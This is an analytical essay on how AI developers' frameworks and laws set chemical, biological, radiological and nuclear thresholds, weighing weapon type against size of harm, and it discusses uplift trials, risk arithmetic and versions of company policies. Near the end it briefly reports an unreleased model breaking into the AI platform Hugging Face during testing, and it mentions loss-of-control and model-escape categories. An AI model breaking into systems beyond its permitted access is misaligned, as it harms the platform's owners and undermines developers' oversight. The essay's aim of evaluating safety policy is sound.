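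Most other studies with human participants assess only written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews several, including a RAND Corporation trial with 45 participants and an OpenAI trial with 100. Neither found a statistically significant gain from using a model in addition to the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares plans by novices who used a model called Beam with plans by novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but a single participant earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Beam's developers reasonably treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

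To get from uplift to a successful attack, Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. If an attacker has to complete every stage, the chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage after completing those before it. In an invented example with four stages, an attacker has a 0.5 chance of success at planning, 0.1 at acquisition, 0.1 at production and 0.2 at delivery. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 1,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 1 in 500, while one that did the same for production would raise it to 1 in 100. The difficult stages leave the most room for uplift, but current biological tests mostly measure planning and parts of enhancement. Anterola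 and colleagues found no agreed AI tests for preparing or delivering an agent.

Attackers may also have more than one way through a stage. If there are two independent routes to the materials, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. A calculation that includes only one route understates the danger. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory robots and AI tools for biological design are weakening the physical barriers at the later stages, so an estimate that is low today may rise.

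Anthropic's expert uplift trials come closest to covering the whole sequence. According to Anterola and colleagues, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the baseline, and those written with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the pattern could be noise. The trials also took place in a laboratory setting and could not include an actual attack.

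The number of attempts is harder to estimate. For cyberattacks, analysts can consult breach reports and catalogues of software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that their base rate is effectively zero. Experts can still estimate how many people might try and how often they would succeed, but they have no record of such attacks to check their estimates against.

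The meaning of a test result depends heavily on how much harm a successful attack would cause. In the invented example, perfect planning adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success. That would add 0.1 expected deaths per attempt if a successful attack killed 100 people, and 1,000 if it killed a million. No test of the model could show which case applies, because that depends on the agent and on how an outbreak would unfold.

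*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes an attempt to simulate the whole path and turn a model's answers into expected casualties per year. For a small open model with weakened safeguards, the method gave about 568 for sarin and 17.5 for anthrax. As Chin notes, the 2001 anthrax letters, one of the worst biological attacks in history, killed five people and infected 17 others. Taken literally, the simulation implies nearly that many anthrax casualties every year from one small model, a toll that nobody has reported. The results also list sarin, a nerve agent, among the bioweapons. Without past attacks to compare them with, even estimates given to two decimal places can be badly wrong.

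In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about rare or novel catastrophes in general. They argue that estimates for such events depend on debatable assumptions and may give a broad range where a regulator wants a clear threshold. They also call a model's capability an imperfect proxy for risk, though one that testers can observe.

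### How far companies model the risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this reasoning companies publish. It scores 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, which means setting out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, Meta scored 41 percent, xAI 31 percent, and the other ten between 4 and 29 percent. xAI got credit for breaking the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five concrete steps.

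No company published probability and severity scores for its risk models, and none defined acceptable risk as probability times severity. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as changes in what attackers can do. Without that information, a company can hardly estimate the number of attempted attacks.

The ratings cover only published documents, so a company that does careful work in private would still score badly. The scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI, which produced the ratings, had helped write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42. Some companies have since changed their documents, including Anthropic, which rewrote its own in 2026.

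A threshold based on weapon type rests on an assumption about harm, and leaving out the estimate makes that assumption harder to check. The low scores therefore favour type-based thresholds less than they first seem to, even though a size-based threshold would need estimates that no company publishes. Meta's high score also shows that the two approaches can work together. Its framework starts from outcomes and maps the ways a model could lead to them, while its testers still ask questions about biology.

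### Objections and replies

The most common objection to sorting by weapon type is that type is a poor proxy for harm. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, experts gave the radiological plans a 21 percent chance of causing the intended mass casualties and the biological plans 2.6 percent. If every successful attack hurt exactly 100 people, the radiological plans would be about eight times as dangerous. The order would reverse if a successful biological attack hurt more than about 800 people while a radiological one still hurt 100, and a contagious agent could hurt far more than 800. The study set a minimum of 100 casualties and did not record how far an attack might exceed it, so we can't tell from its results which plans were worse.

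One reply is that evaluators can report results for each agent or group of agents and have specialists estimate the harm from each. This works well for testing, which already involves particular agents. Setting thresholds this way, however, would mean accepting much of the critics' case, because the limit on uplift would depend on the estimated harm, and weapon type would only help to organise the work.

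Critics also complain that evaluators test what is easy to test. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies concentrated on access to information, which is only an early step, and called for analysis of the whole path to an attack. Several of these critics worked for AI developers, which had an interest in the answer, but later evaluators have admitted the same problem. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the evaluators say they relied on benchmark scores because they lacked comprehensive human studies and access to more hazardous private question sets. They did not test some potentially serious abilities, such as carrying out biological research autonomously. Meta's evaluators say their tests do not cover every ability that could matter in real use.

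Changing the categories would not solve this problem, because testers assessing pandemic-class risk would also find it easier to ask virology questions than to watch people work in a laboratory for eight weeks. But type labels can make the gap harder to notice. A company that reports testing for "biological risk" may have tested little beyond planning, and readers would have to study the details to find out.

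The strongest challenge to the type-based approach is that evaluators can also build tests around a class of harm. They could ask only about agents able to cause pandemics, and some already come close to this. Beam's developers chose what they called a high-harm biological weapon for their trial, and Hong and colleagues modelled the making of a virus. A pandemic test is practical because every agent it covers is biological, so virologists can write the questions and a filter can recognise the subject. A mass-casualty test would lack that advantage because it spans several fields.

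A pandemic test requires someone to decide which agents could spread widely enough to qualify, and for a modified or new agent that decision would rest on a forecast. A developer that ran only this test would also have missed the radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found. How much that omission matters depends on how much harm a radiological attack could do.

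## The case for grouping by size of harm

Knowing a weapon's type, such as radiological, is not enough to tell how much harm an attack could do. People who prefer to sort by size of harm want developers to estimate that harm first, because it determines how much any uplift matters.

### The argument from the purpose of thresholds

The argument has three steps:

1. A capability threshold exists to prevent harm above some size.
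2. Safeguards are costly, so they should get stronger as the harm they prevent gets larger.
3. The categories that trigger safeguards should therefore track the size of the harm.

A chatbot that warns people not to mix bleach with ammonia also reveals a little chemistry that a poisoner could use, but no company would withhold a model for that reason.

The second step rests on the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science* that calls for mandatory rules, concerns biological models, which are AI systems trained on data such as genetic sequences. A model that can design a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy could also help someone design a more dangerous virus that evades immunity from vaccines. Restricting such a model would slow medical research, so only a large danger justifies the restriction.

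*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the data used to train these models. It proposes five levels of data, numbered 0 to 4, with pandemic risk rising at each level. The vast majority of biological data would fall in level 0 and carry no restrictions. The data of concern include results from experiments on what makes viruses from pandemic-prone families spread more easily. All five levels contain biological data, so sorting by weapon type could not separate them.

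The third step is weaker. It applies only to the categories that trigger safeguards, so a company could accept it and still organise its tests by subject. It also bases safeguards on harm without mentioning likelihood. The two invented attacks in the opening section each caused 5 expected deaths a year, though one killed 10 people per success and the other a million, because the deadlier attack succeeded much less often.

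Defenders of size-based sorting can reply that AI assistance could add more expected deaths from a pandemic attack than from chemical attacks. The chemical attackers in that example made two attempts a year and succeeded one time in four. If an AI system made them certain to succeed, the expected toll would rise from 5 deaths a year to 20 and could go no higher without more attempts. The chance of a successful pandemic attack was 1 in 10,000. A system that raised it only to 1 in 1,000 would bring the expected toll to 0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 50 deaths a year. Very large, very unlikely events therefore leave the most room for AI to increase expected deaths. But this argument depends on the low starting probability, which nobody can check against past attacks.

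### The pandemic-first proposal

Biosecurity researchers have made a detailed case for putting the largest harms first. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) objected to how evaluators were then testing chatbots, as in the RAND and OpenAI trials of attack planning. The researchers, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought "bioweapons planning" was both too vague and too narrow a target for testing. They wanted evaluators to ask whether a model makes high-consequence events meaningfully more likely, "regardless of human intent".

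They used "high-consequence events" to mean new human pandemics, comparable epidemics among animals or plants, and other widespread environmental harm. This class leaves out much of what counts as a biological weapon, including ricin and anthrax. It also covers dangers that appear on no list of weapons, such as a crop disease that never infects people, or a laboratory accident with an engineered virus, even if the scientists were trying to make a vaccine.

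Pannu and colleagues gave two main reasons for starting with this class. First, once such an event begins, there may be little chance to stop it. Second, evaluators cannot test for every possible biological accident or misuse, however small, and restrictions broad enough to cover them all would hold back too much science and preparation for natural outbreaks.

They also wanted evaluators to test for dangerous abilities rather than knowledge of particular pathogens. Governments use lists to control who may hold or export pathogens, and lists are easy to follow. But a list cannot include a virus that nobody has made yet. A model that could predict which changes would help an unlisted virus spread might look safe on a test about listed ones.

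The peer-reviewed version of the proposal is more moderate. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) followed a 2024 US policy on research that could do harm if misused, which has two categories of risky experimental results. They matched each result with AI abilities that might help someone achieve it. The first category has nine kinds of result, such as making a toxin more poisonous. The second has four, all involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers wanted evaluators to assess both categories but start with the second, because agents that do not spread between people are "self-limited". They acknowledged that traditional biosafety practice instead gives more attention to smaller, more common risks.

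Making a pathogen more virulent appears in both categories, depending on whether the pathogen could cause a pandemic. An evaluator who tests abilities therefore still has to make some judgment about the pathogen. The evidence was also thin, since the researchers counted only one AI ability on their list that anyone had fully achieved and validated in 2025, which was generating viral variants that evade existing immunity.

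The proposal also mixes the two groupings. Pannu and colleagues were writing about biology and sorted risks by size of harm within it. They did not rank a pandemic against a nuclear explosion, and they admitted that it was difficult to quantify how much acceleration from AI should count. Their work supports dividing the biological category but leaves open how to treat the other three weapon types.

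### Meta's outcomes, CB1 and CB2

Most developers have not adopted even that division. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, compares the thresholds developers had published. These typically depend on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. They specify a weapon type and a kind of attacker but no size of harm.

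Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) instead started from catastrophic outcomes, then identified "threat scenarios", the ways an attacker might cause those outcomes, and the abilities a model would need to help. Meta reasoned that outcomes change less than AI abilities do, so thresholds tied to outcomes should last longer. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had an ability with both good and bad uses. This second reason is fair, though it also suited a company that planned to keep releasing its models openly.

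An outcome had to meet four criteria to get onto Meta's list. Its harm had to be devastating and large in scale, and Meta had to be able to simulate a plausible path to it. It also had to be out of reach with existing tools, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three chemical and biological outcomes, labelled CB1, CB2 and CB3, qualified. Meta has since replaced the framework, and the table compares the two versions.

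| Outcome | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
|---|---|---|
| CB1 | Known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to attackers of low or moderate skill | Same, for biological or chemical weapons |
| CB2 | High-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, spread to highly skilled attackers | Same, but for biological or chemical weapons |
| CB3 | Highly skilled attackers develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | Same |

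CB1 covers medium-impact weapons and CB2 covers high-impact ones, but they also differ in the attackers' skill and, in the 2025 version, in weapon type. In that version, a chemical weapon could appear only under CB1, so its type limited how serious Meta could consider it. The newer wording removes that limit. Neither version gives a casualty figure for the outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell where medium impact ends.

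Meta's response to a dangerous model was also the same for every outcome, including CB1 and CB2. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards any threat scenario. It would stop development if a scenario would not happen without the model and Meta could not reduce the risk. The second step of the argument is that safeguards should become stronger as the harm grows, but Meta used size of harm only to decide what went on the list.

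The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* shows how much the distinction mattered in practice. The evaluators assessed Code World Model, a programming model that Meta released openly, under the 2025 framework. They ran one set of tests for both CB1 and CB2, with a focus on biology. Meta developed two of the tests with outside experts and based them on "proxy agents", which resemble dangerous organisms but could do less harm. One of the two covered bacteria, viruses and toxins together. A combined score of this kind cannot show whether a model helps more with a poison or with a contagious virus.

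Meta also reached its verdict by comparing models, not by estimating harm. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, Code World Model scored 23.8 percent, about the same as the 22 percent for human experts. Three other openly available models scored between 25.7 and 40.7 percent. On the other biological tests, Code World Model also scored at or below the level of its rivals. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of CB1 or CB2 and rated the risk "moderate". This is a reasonable way to judge whether one more model makes a difference, but it works equally well for harms of any size.

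The evaluators did not retrain the model to remove its safety training or strengthen its dangerous abilities, because they assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption fits CB1 better than CB2. It is plausible for a small group with little skill, but CB2 concerns well-resourced and highly skilled attackers, who could find someone to do the retraining.

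Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 version, moves further towards size of harm in some places. The 2025 version described cyber outcomes mainly as technical feats, such as automatically finding serious flaws in popular software. The new version also requires the attack to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. It allows Meta to release a model in the "high" risk class once the company has put safeguards in place and shown that they work.

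The new framework also adds loss of control over AI systems, an example of how a list of outcomes can grow beyond weapons. Meta defined this risk by the failure of particular controls, such as the ability to monitor a system while it operates, rather than by the harm it might cause, because many of the possible harms may not be foreseeable. An approach based on outcomes can include unfamiliar dangers, but it gives little guidance when nobody can describe the outcome.

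Meta now applies the new framework. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) says the company could not rule out that the model reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The headline finding covers the whole chemical and biological domain, so a reader who sees only that finding cannot tell whether the concern was a medium-impact chemical weapon or a new contagious agent.

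### Government precedents

Governments began sorting dangers by size before AI developers did. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, a public assessment of threats to the country that includes a class for catastrophic events. The Forum also notes that the nuclear energy and finance sectors separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

The closest precedent for weapons comes from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, estimated how likely terrorists were to use various biological agents and how much harm would follow. Later assessments extended the approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so that officials could compare the types on a common scale. Because the assessments combined likelihood with harm, they are a precedent for ranking by risk more than by size of harm alone.

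A National Academies committee severely criticised the 2006 assessment in a 2008 review subtitled *A Call for Change*. The committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected that the department treated terrorists' choices as chance events with set probabilities, even though terrorists can observe a country's defences and change their plans.

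The last criticism is about likelihood, so it does not undermine the comparison of consequences. The complaint about excessive detail is more worrying for sorting by size, because the department had access to intelligence and specialist modellers that few AI companies could match. A company could more easily defend broad classes than a casualty estimate for each agent.

### Estimating size before an attack

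Critics object that a threshold has to work before a company releases its model, when nobody can know the size of an attack, but placing an agent in a class requires much less than predicting a death toll. The US research policy that Pannu and colleagues followed gives priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, and reviewers can recognise such experiments without waiting for an outbreak. Scientists usually know whether a disease caused by a natural agent passes between people. Modified agents are harder to place because evaluators would have to rely on a forecast.

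Harm also depends on the attacker, the weather and the medical response, and these affect contagious and non-contagious agents differently. Suppose an attack infects ten people, each infected person infects two others, and the outbreak lasts for ten rounds of transmission. The total would be 10 × (1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁰), or 20,470 infections. Better weather for the attacker might double the number of people first infected, which would double the total to 40,940. If doctors and officials reduced the spread from 2 new infections per person to 1.5, the total would fall to about 1,710. If they reduced it to 0.8, the outbreak would die out after about 50 infections.

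The response to an outbreak can matter far more than the conditions on the day of the attack, and it can move the same release from one class of harm to another. Developers can deal with this by setting the assumed conditions in advance, as Meta does in part when it specifies how skilled the attackers are. An estimate would then describe the harm a certain kind of group could do against a certain level of medical care. Two companies that made different assumptions could still put the same agent in different classes, so they would have to publish their assumptions for anyone to compare the results.

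### Smaller attacks and arbitrary borders

A threshold set at pandemic scale could let through a model that helps people carry out attacks that kill dozens. Such attacks have happened, while a deliberate pandemic remains a projection. Pannu and colleagues answer that they want evaluators to test for the worst harms first and for others afterwards. This is a good answer only if evaluators get to the other harms. Developers can also train models to refuse to help with smaller attacks without setting a capability threshold for them. Meta similarly uses other safety processes for catastrophic harms that don't meet one of its four criteria.

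*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that governments should concentrate for now on threats that researchers can study with evidence, such as AI help in getting dangerous genetic sequences past screening, and automated laboratories that carry out narrow procedures on their own. It warns against speculation that confuses what a model can do with what an attacker intends or could carry out. The disagreement with the pandemic-first proposal is smaller than it sounds, because Pannu and colleagues also list evasion of screening among their concerns, and someone who evades it might be trying to obtain either a toxin or a pandemic virus.

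The borders between classes of harm are harder to defend. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-step scale. "Substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. An attack that killed 500 people would be in the same class as one that killed 900,000, while an attack that killed 1.1 million would be in a higher one. The paper's financial steps leave a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

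The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10 percent threshold. They also doubt that the scale's steps are equivalent for different kinds of harm.

Narrower steps, such as one for each tenfold increase in deaths, would reduce the problem but not remove it. Sorting by weapon type needs no such numbers, although its categories can also overlap, as with toxins. The border of the pandemic class has a physical basis, because an outbreak can keep growing only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. No similar break separates a nerve-agent attack that kills sixty people from a nuclear explosion that kills a hundred thousand, so anyone who wanted different safeguards for them would have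 to choose a death toll as the cutoff.

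## Frameworks and laws that use both

Most companies and lawmakers name the weapon types and then also consider the size of the harm, hoping to keep the advantages of each grouping. Chemists can still write the chemistry questions, and a model that helps with a small poisoning need not trigger safeguards meant for a pandemic.

How well a mix of weapon type and size of harm works depends on how drafters use size. Suppose a poison gas could kill at most 200 people. If drafters use size only to decide which weapon types to list, chemical weapons may qualify because some could kill more people, and help with this gas then counts. If they set a minimum of 1,000 deaths per incident, the same help does not count. Drafters can also include a minimum harm in one threshold and not in another.

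### OpenAI's list and its revisions

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework started from weapon type, with one CBRN category divided into four levels of risk: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model reached Medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. It reached High if it enabled people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to make a known threat, or enabled an expert to develop a new one. It reached Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, let anyone make a known one, or make a regulated or new threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI would not release a model that stayed above Medium after safeguards, and would not continue developing one that stayed above High.

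These levels depend mostly on who gets help and how new the weapon is. Only the "highly dangerous" route to Critical refers to the weapon's severity. Read literally, the levels would have stopped development of a model that let anyone build a dirty bomb, as well as one that helped an expert design a pandemic virus. OpenAI called its levels speculative and admitted that operational efficiency and a wish for a short list had influenced the grouping. However, it thought the High level called for drastic action especially on chemical and biological risks, because attackers can get those materials more easily.

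Size became explicit in the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). There the company defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It would track an area of ability only if the risk met five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the AI ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
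3. Severe: the harm would meet the definition above.
4. Net new: attackers could not already achieve the outcome at that scale, cost or level of skill with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing practical to undo it.

OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced this list. The main addition to Meta's four criteria is that testers must be able to measure the ability.

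OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes chemical and biological risks among its tracked categories, which it describes as areas with mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion, a separate category in 2023, because its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into a new group called Research Categories, for areas where it wants better threat models and tests before it sets thresholds. Whether the framework tracks a weapon type therefore depends on the state of testing as well as the harm the weapon could do.

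OpenAI also cut the levels to two. A model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI warns that this would make attacks more likely and more frequent. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI warns of millions of deaths. In terms of the formula N × P × h, High is mainly about more attempts (N) and a better chance of success (P), while Critical is mainly about more harm per success (h). The 2025 version therefore grades loosely by size of harm within a type-based category. It also drops the 2023 rule that made a model Critical if it let anyone build a dirty bomb.

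The size of the harm also determines the order of testing. In a footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but puts biological evaluations first because biological threats could be more severe. It then uses the biological results as the indicator for both. This saves effort, and it works if models improve at biology and chemistry together. The uplift study by Gupta and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, because specialists rated the model's chemical instruction expert-level far more often than its biological instruction. A developer that tested only biology could have underestimated that model's help with chemical weapons. The greater severity of biological threats is a good reason to test for them first, but it doesn't by itself justify using those tests to judge chemical risk.

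GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, is a version of OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, that refuses fewer biology questions and is available only to organisations OpenAI approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk and Critical for cybersecurity. The model answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly on a test of biological-risk knowledge, just under the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide, the score rose to 85 percent and the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations.

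The deciding figure was a test score, which required no estimate of casualties. OpenAI had considered the size of harm earlier, when it chose which areas to track and put biology first. The two ratings also show why it helps to rate each subject separately. The same model weights can be Critical in one field and High in another, and a single score for "severe harm" would not have shown that difference.

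### A second document for regulators

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It brings back the full CBRN category and uses a much lower threshold for the size of harm. The risks it covers include those of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

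OpenAI's two definitions set very different thresholds. "Thousands" of people is at least 20 times as many as 50, while "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 100 times as much as $1 billion, which implies a different ratio of money to lives in each definition. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework is its own approach to the most serious risks and may define catastrophe differently from the law. Having separate definitions is reasonable, but a reader who sees a risk called "severe" has to check which document the word comes from.

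The governance framework also treats the four weapon types unequally. It has three tiers of CBRN ability. In Tier 1, the model gives little more help than public information, or gives experts minor uplift. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of 2025, and both mention only chemical and biological threats. If OpenAI found, as Gupta and colleagues did, that a model gave novices material uplift in planning a radiological attack, the result would exceed Tier 1, but no higher tier describes it. OpenAI says it will continue to develop threat models for nuclear and radiological risks, so the gap may close. For now, a regulator who sees "CBRN" at the head of the table could assume that all four types have thresholds.

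The Preparedness Framework is due to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI considered the document a poor fit for the systems it was now building. The causes were that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Neither involved chemical or biological weapons, so the rewrite may leave those categories unchanged.

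The new version of the framework does not seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 announcement. The October rating of GPT-Rosalind-6 and a November launch covered in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* used the same levels. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must now pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public.

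### Anthropic and the COVID-19 comparison

Anthropic has also gone from four weapon types to two in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework like OpenAI's with a public version history (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. The thresholds in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, name only chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear work could still be covered indirectly by another threshold, for AI systems that automate research in fields such as weapons development, but Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently test only for automation of AI research.

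Version 3.0 sets a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new ones. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It crosses the higher threshold if it can significantly help stronger attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to do the same with weapons whose potential damage is "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

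Anthropic revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to match the danger it had in mind more closely. By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described weapons that could have consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. Anthropic had lowered the required harm but also changed the required ability. A model must now be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. With the model, that team could take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The team would have needed such a specialist if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

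It's hard to say whether the newer threshold is stricter. A model that helps such a team a good deal towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19, while leaving it needing the specialist, could have crossed the threshold in February but might not in July. A model that replaces the specialist, where the worst weapon it could help produce would do about as much harm as COVID-19, would cross the July threshold but not the February one. The lower level of harm makes Anthropic's policy stricter, but the focus on replacing the specialist may make it looser.

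The comparison to COVID-19 is concrete, because most people have some idea of what the pandemic did. But it killed millions of people and also did enormous economic damage, and Anthropic doesn't specify which a weapon has to match. It's therefore unclear whether an agent that closed borders and businesses for a year but killed far fewer people would qualify.

The COVID-19 comparison in Anthropic's higher threshold also fits only biological weapons, although the threshold covers chemical weapons too. Chemical harm does not spread by itself, so it is difficult to imagine a chemical weapon with consequences on that scale. Almost anything that crossed the threshold would be biological, and probably contagious, so it is in effect a threshold for pandemic-class weapons.

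The lower threshold is much vaguer about size because Anthropic does not put a number on "catastrophic damages". Elsewhere, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. If "catastrophic" had the same meaning in the lower threshold, that threshold would require at least as much harm as the higher one, which Anthropic can hardly have intended. Anthropic leaves statutory definitions, such as California's, to separate compliance documents.

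The safeguards do become stronger at the higher threshold, though less in Anthropic's own plans than in its advice to the industry. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to more uses of the model, and to make policy recommendations on the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt protection that can defeat well-funded attackers, including security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Both steps depend as much on the kind of attacker Anthropic expects as on the size of the harm, because keeping a wealthy group from stealing a model takes stronger security than stopping a small one.

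### Google DeepMind, the EU and California

Google DeepMind ties the size of harm to uplift more directly. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets a CBRN threshold at the point where a model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. This threshold combines weapon type, attacker, likelihood and size of harm in a single test, which comes close to the product N × P × h. The framework gives no figure for "severe", so evaluators have the difficult task of deciding how much harm qualifies.

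Some frameworks cover a risk if it is either on a list or serious enough in its own right. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks with large effects on health, safety or society. The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction similarly gave weapons two ways to qualify.

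The listed risks have no minimum number of victims. OpenAI, which uses its governance framework as its public summary under the Code, describes CBRN risk as covering both accidents and attacks, including models that make an attack easier or more damaging. The size of the harm matters when a developer decides how much risk it will accept, and OpenAI grades that risk mainly by what the model can help people do.

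California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by both a minimum harm and a list of dangers. A model must be able to materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, certain attacks or crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Pentagon's definition of WMD also combines a list with a minimum harm.

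California's form gives companies more certainty, but the European form is less likely to miss a new danger. Suppose that a chatbot gives someone expert help with an ordinary fertiliser bomb that kills 200 people. The death toll is well over California's minimum, but the incident is outside the state's list because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon and a person carried out the attack. In Europe the developer would at least have to consider whether such a risk was serious enough to add. Suppose instead that the worst a model could do was help someone poison five people with chlorine. That is below California's minimum, but it belongs to a category listed in the European Code, so the developer has to rely on its own risk tiers to set it aside.

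OpenAI's governance framework also summarizes the size test differently from California's law. The framework mentions "fatalities", while the law also counts serious injuries, which matters for chemical weapons. If a blister agent killed ten people and seriously injured 300, the attack would meet the legal minimum but not OpenAI's stated figure. OpenAI presents the figure as one example of what it covers, so it may well count such an attack anyway, but the framework should mention injuries.

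The table compares the texts by the weapon types they name, the size they state and the way they join the two.

| Text | Weapon types named | Size stated | How type and size are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | CBRN | Millions of deaths, in the explanation of Critical | Type comes first; levels rise mainly with access and novelty |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological for research only | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Size is one of five criteria for tracking a type; two levels of ability follow |
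| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | CBRN, but only chemical and biological in the upper tiers | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Size helps to define the risks covered; tiers depend on ability |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Chemical and biological | "Far beyond" COVID-19, for new weapons | Size is part of the higher threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, for new weapons | Size is part of the higher threshold, with a more demanding test of ability |
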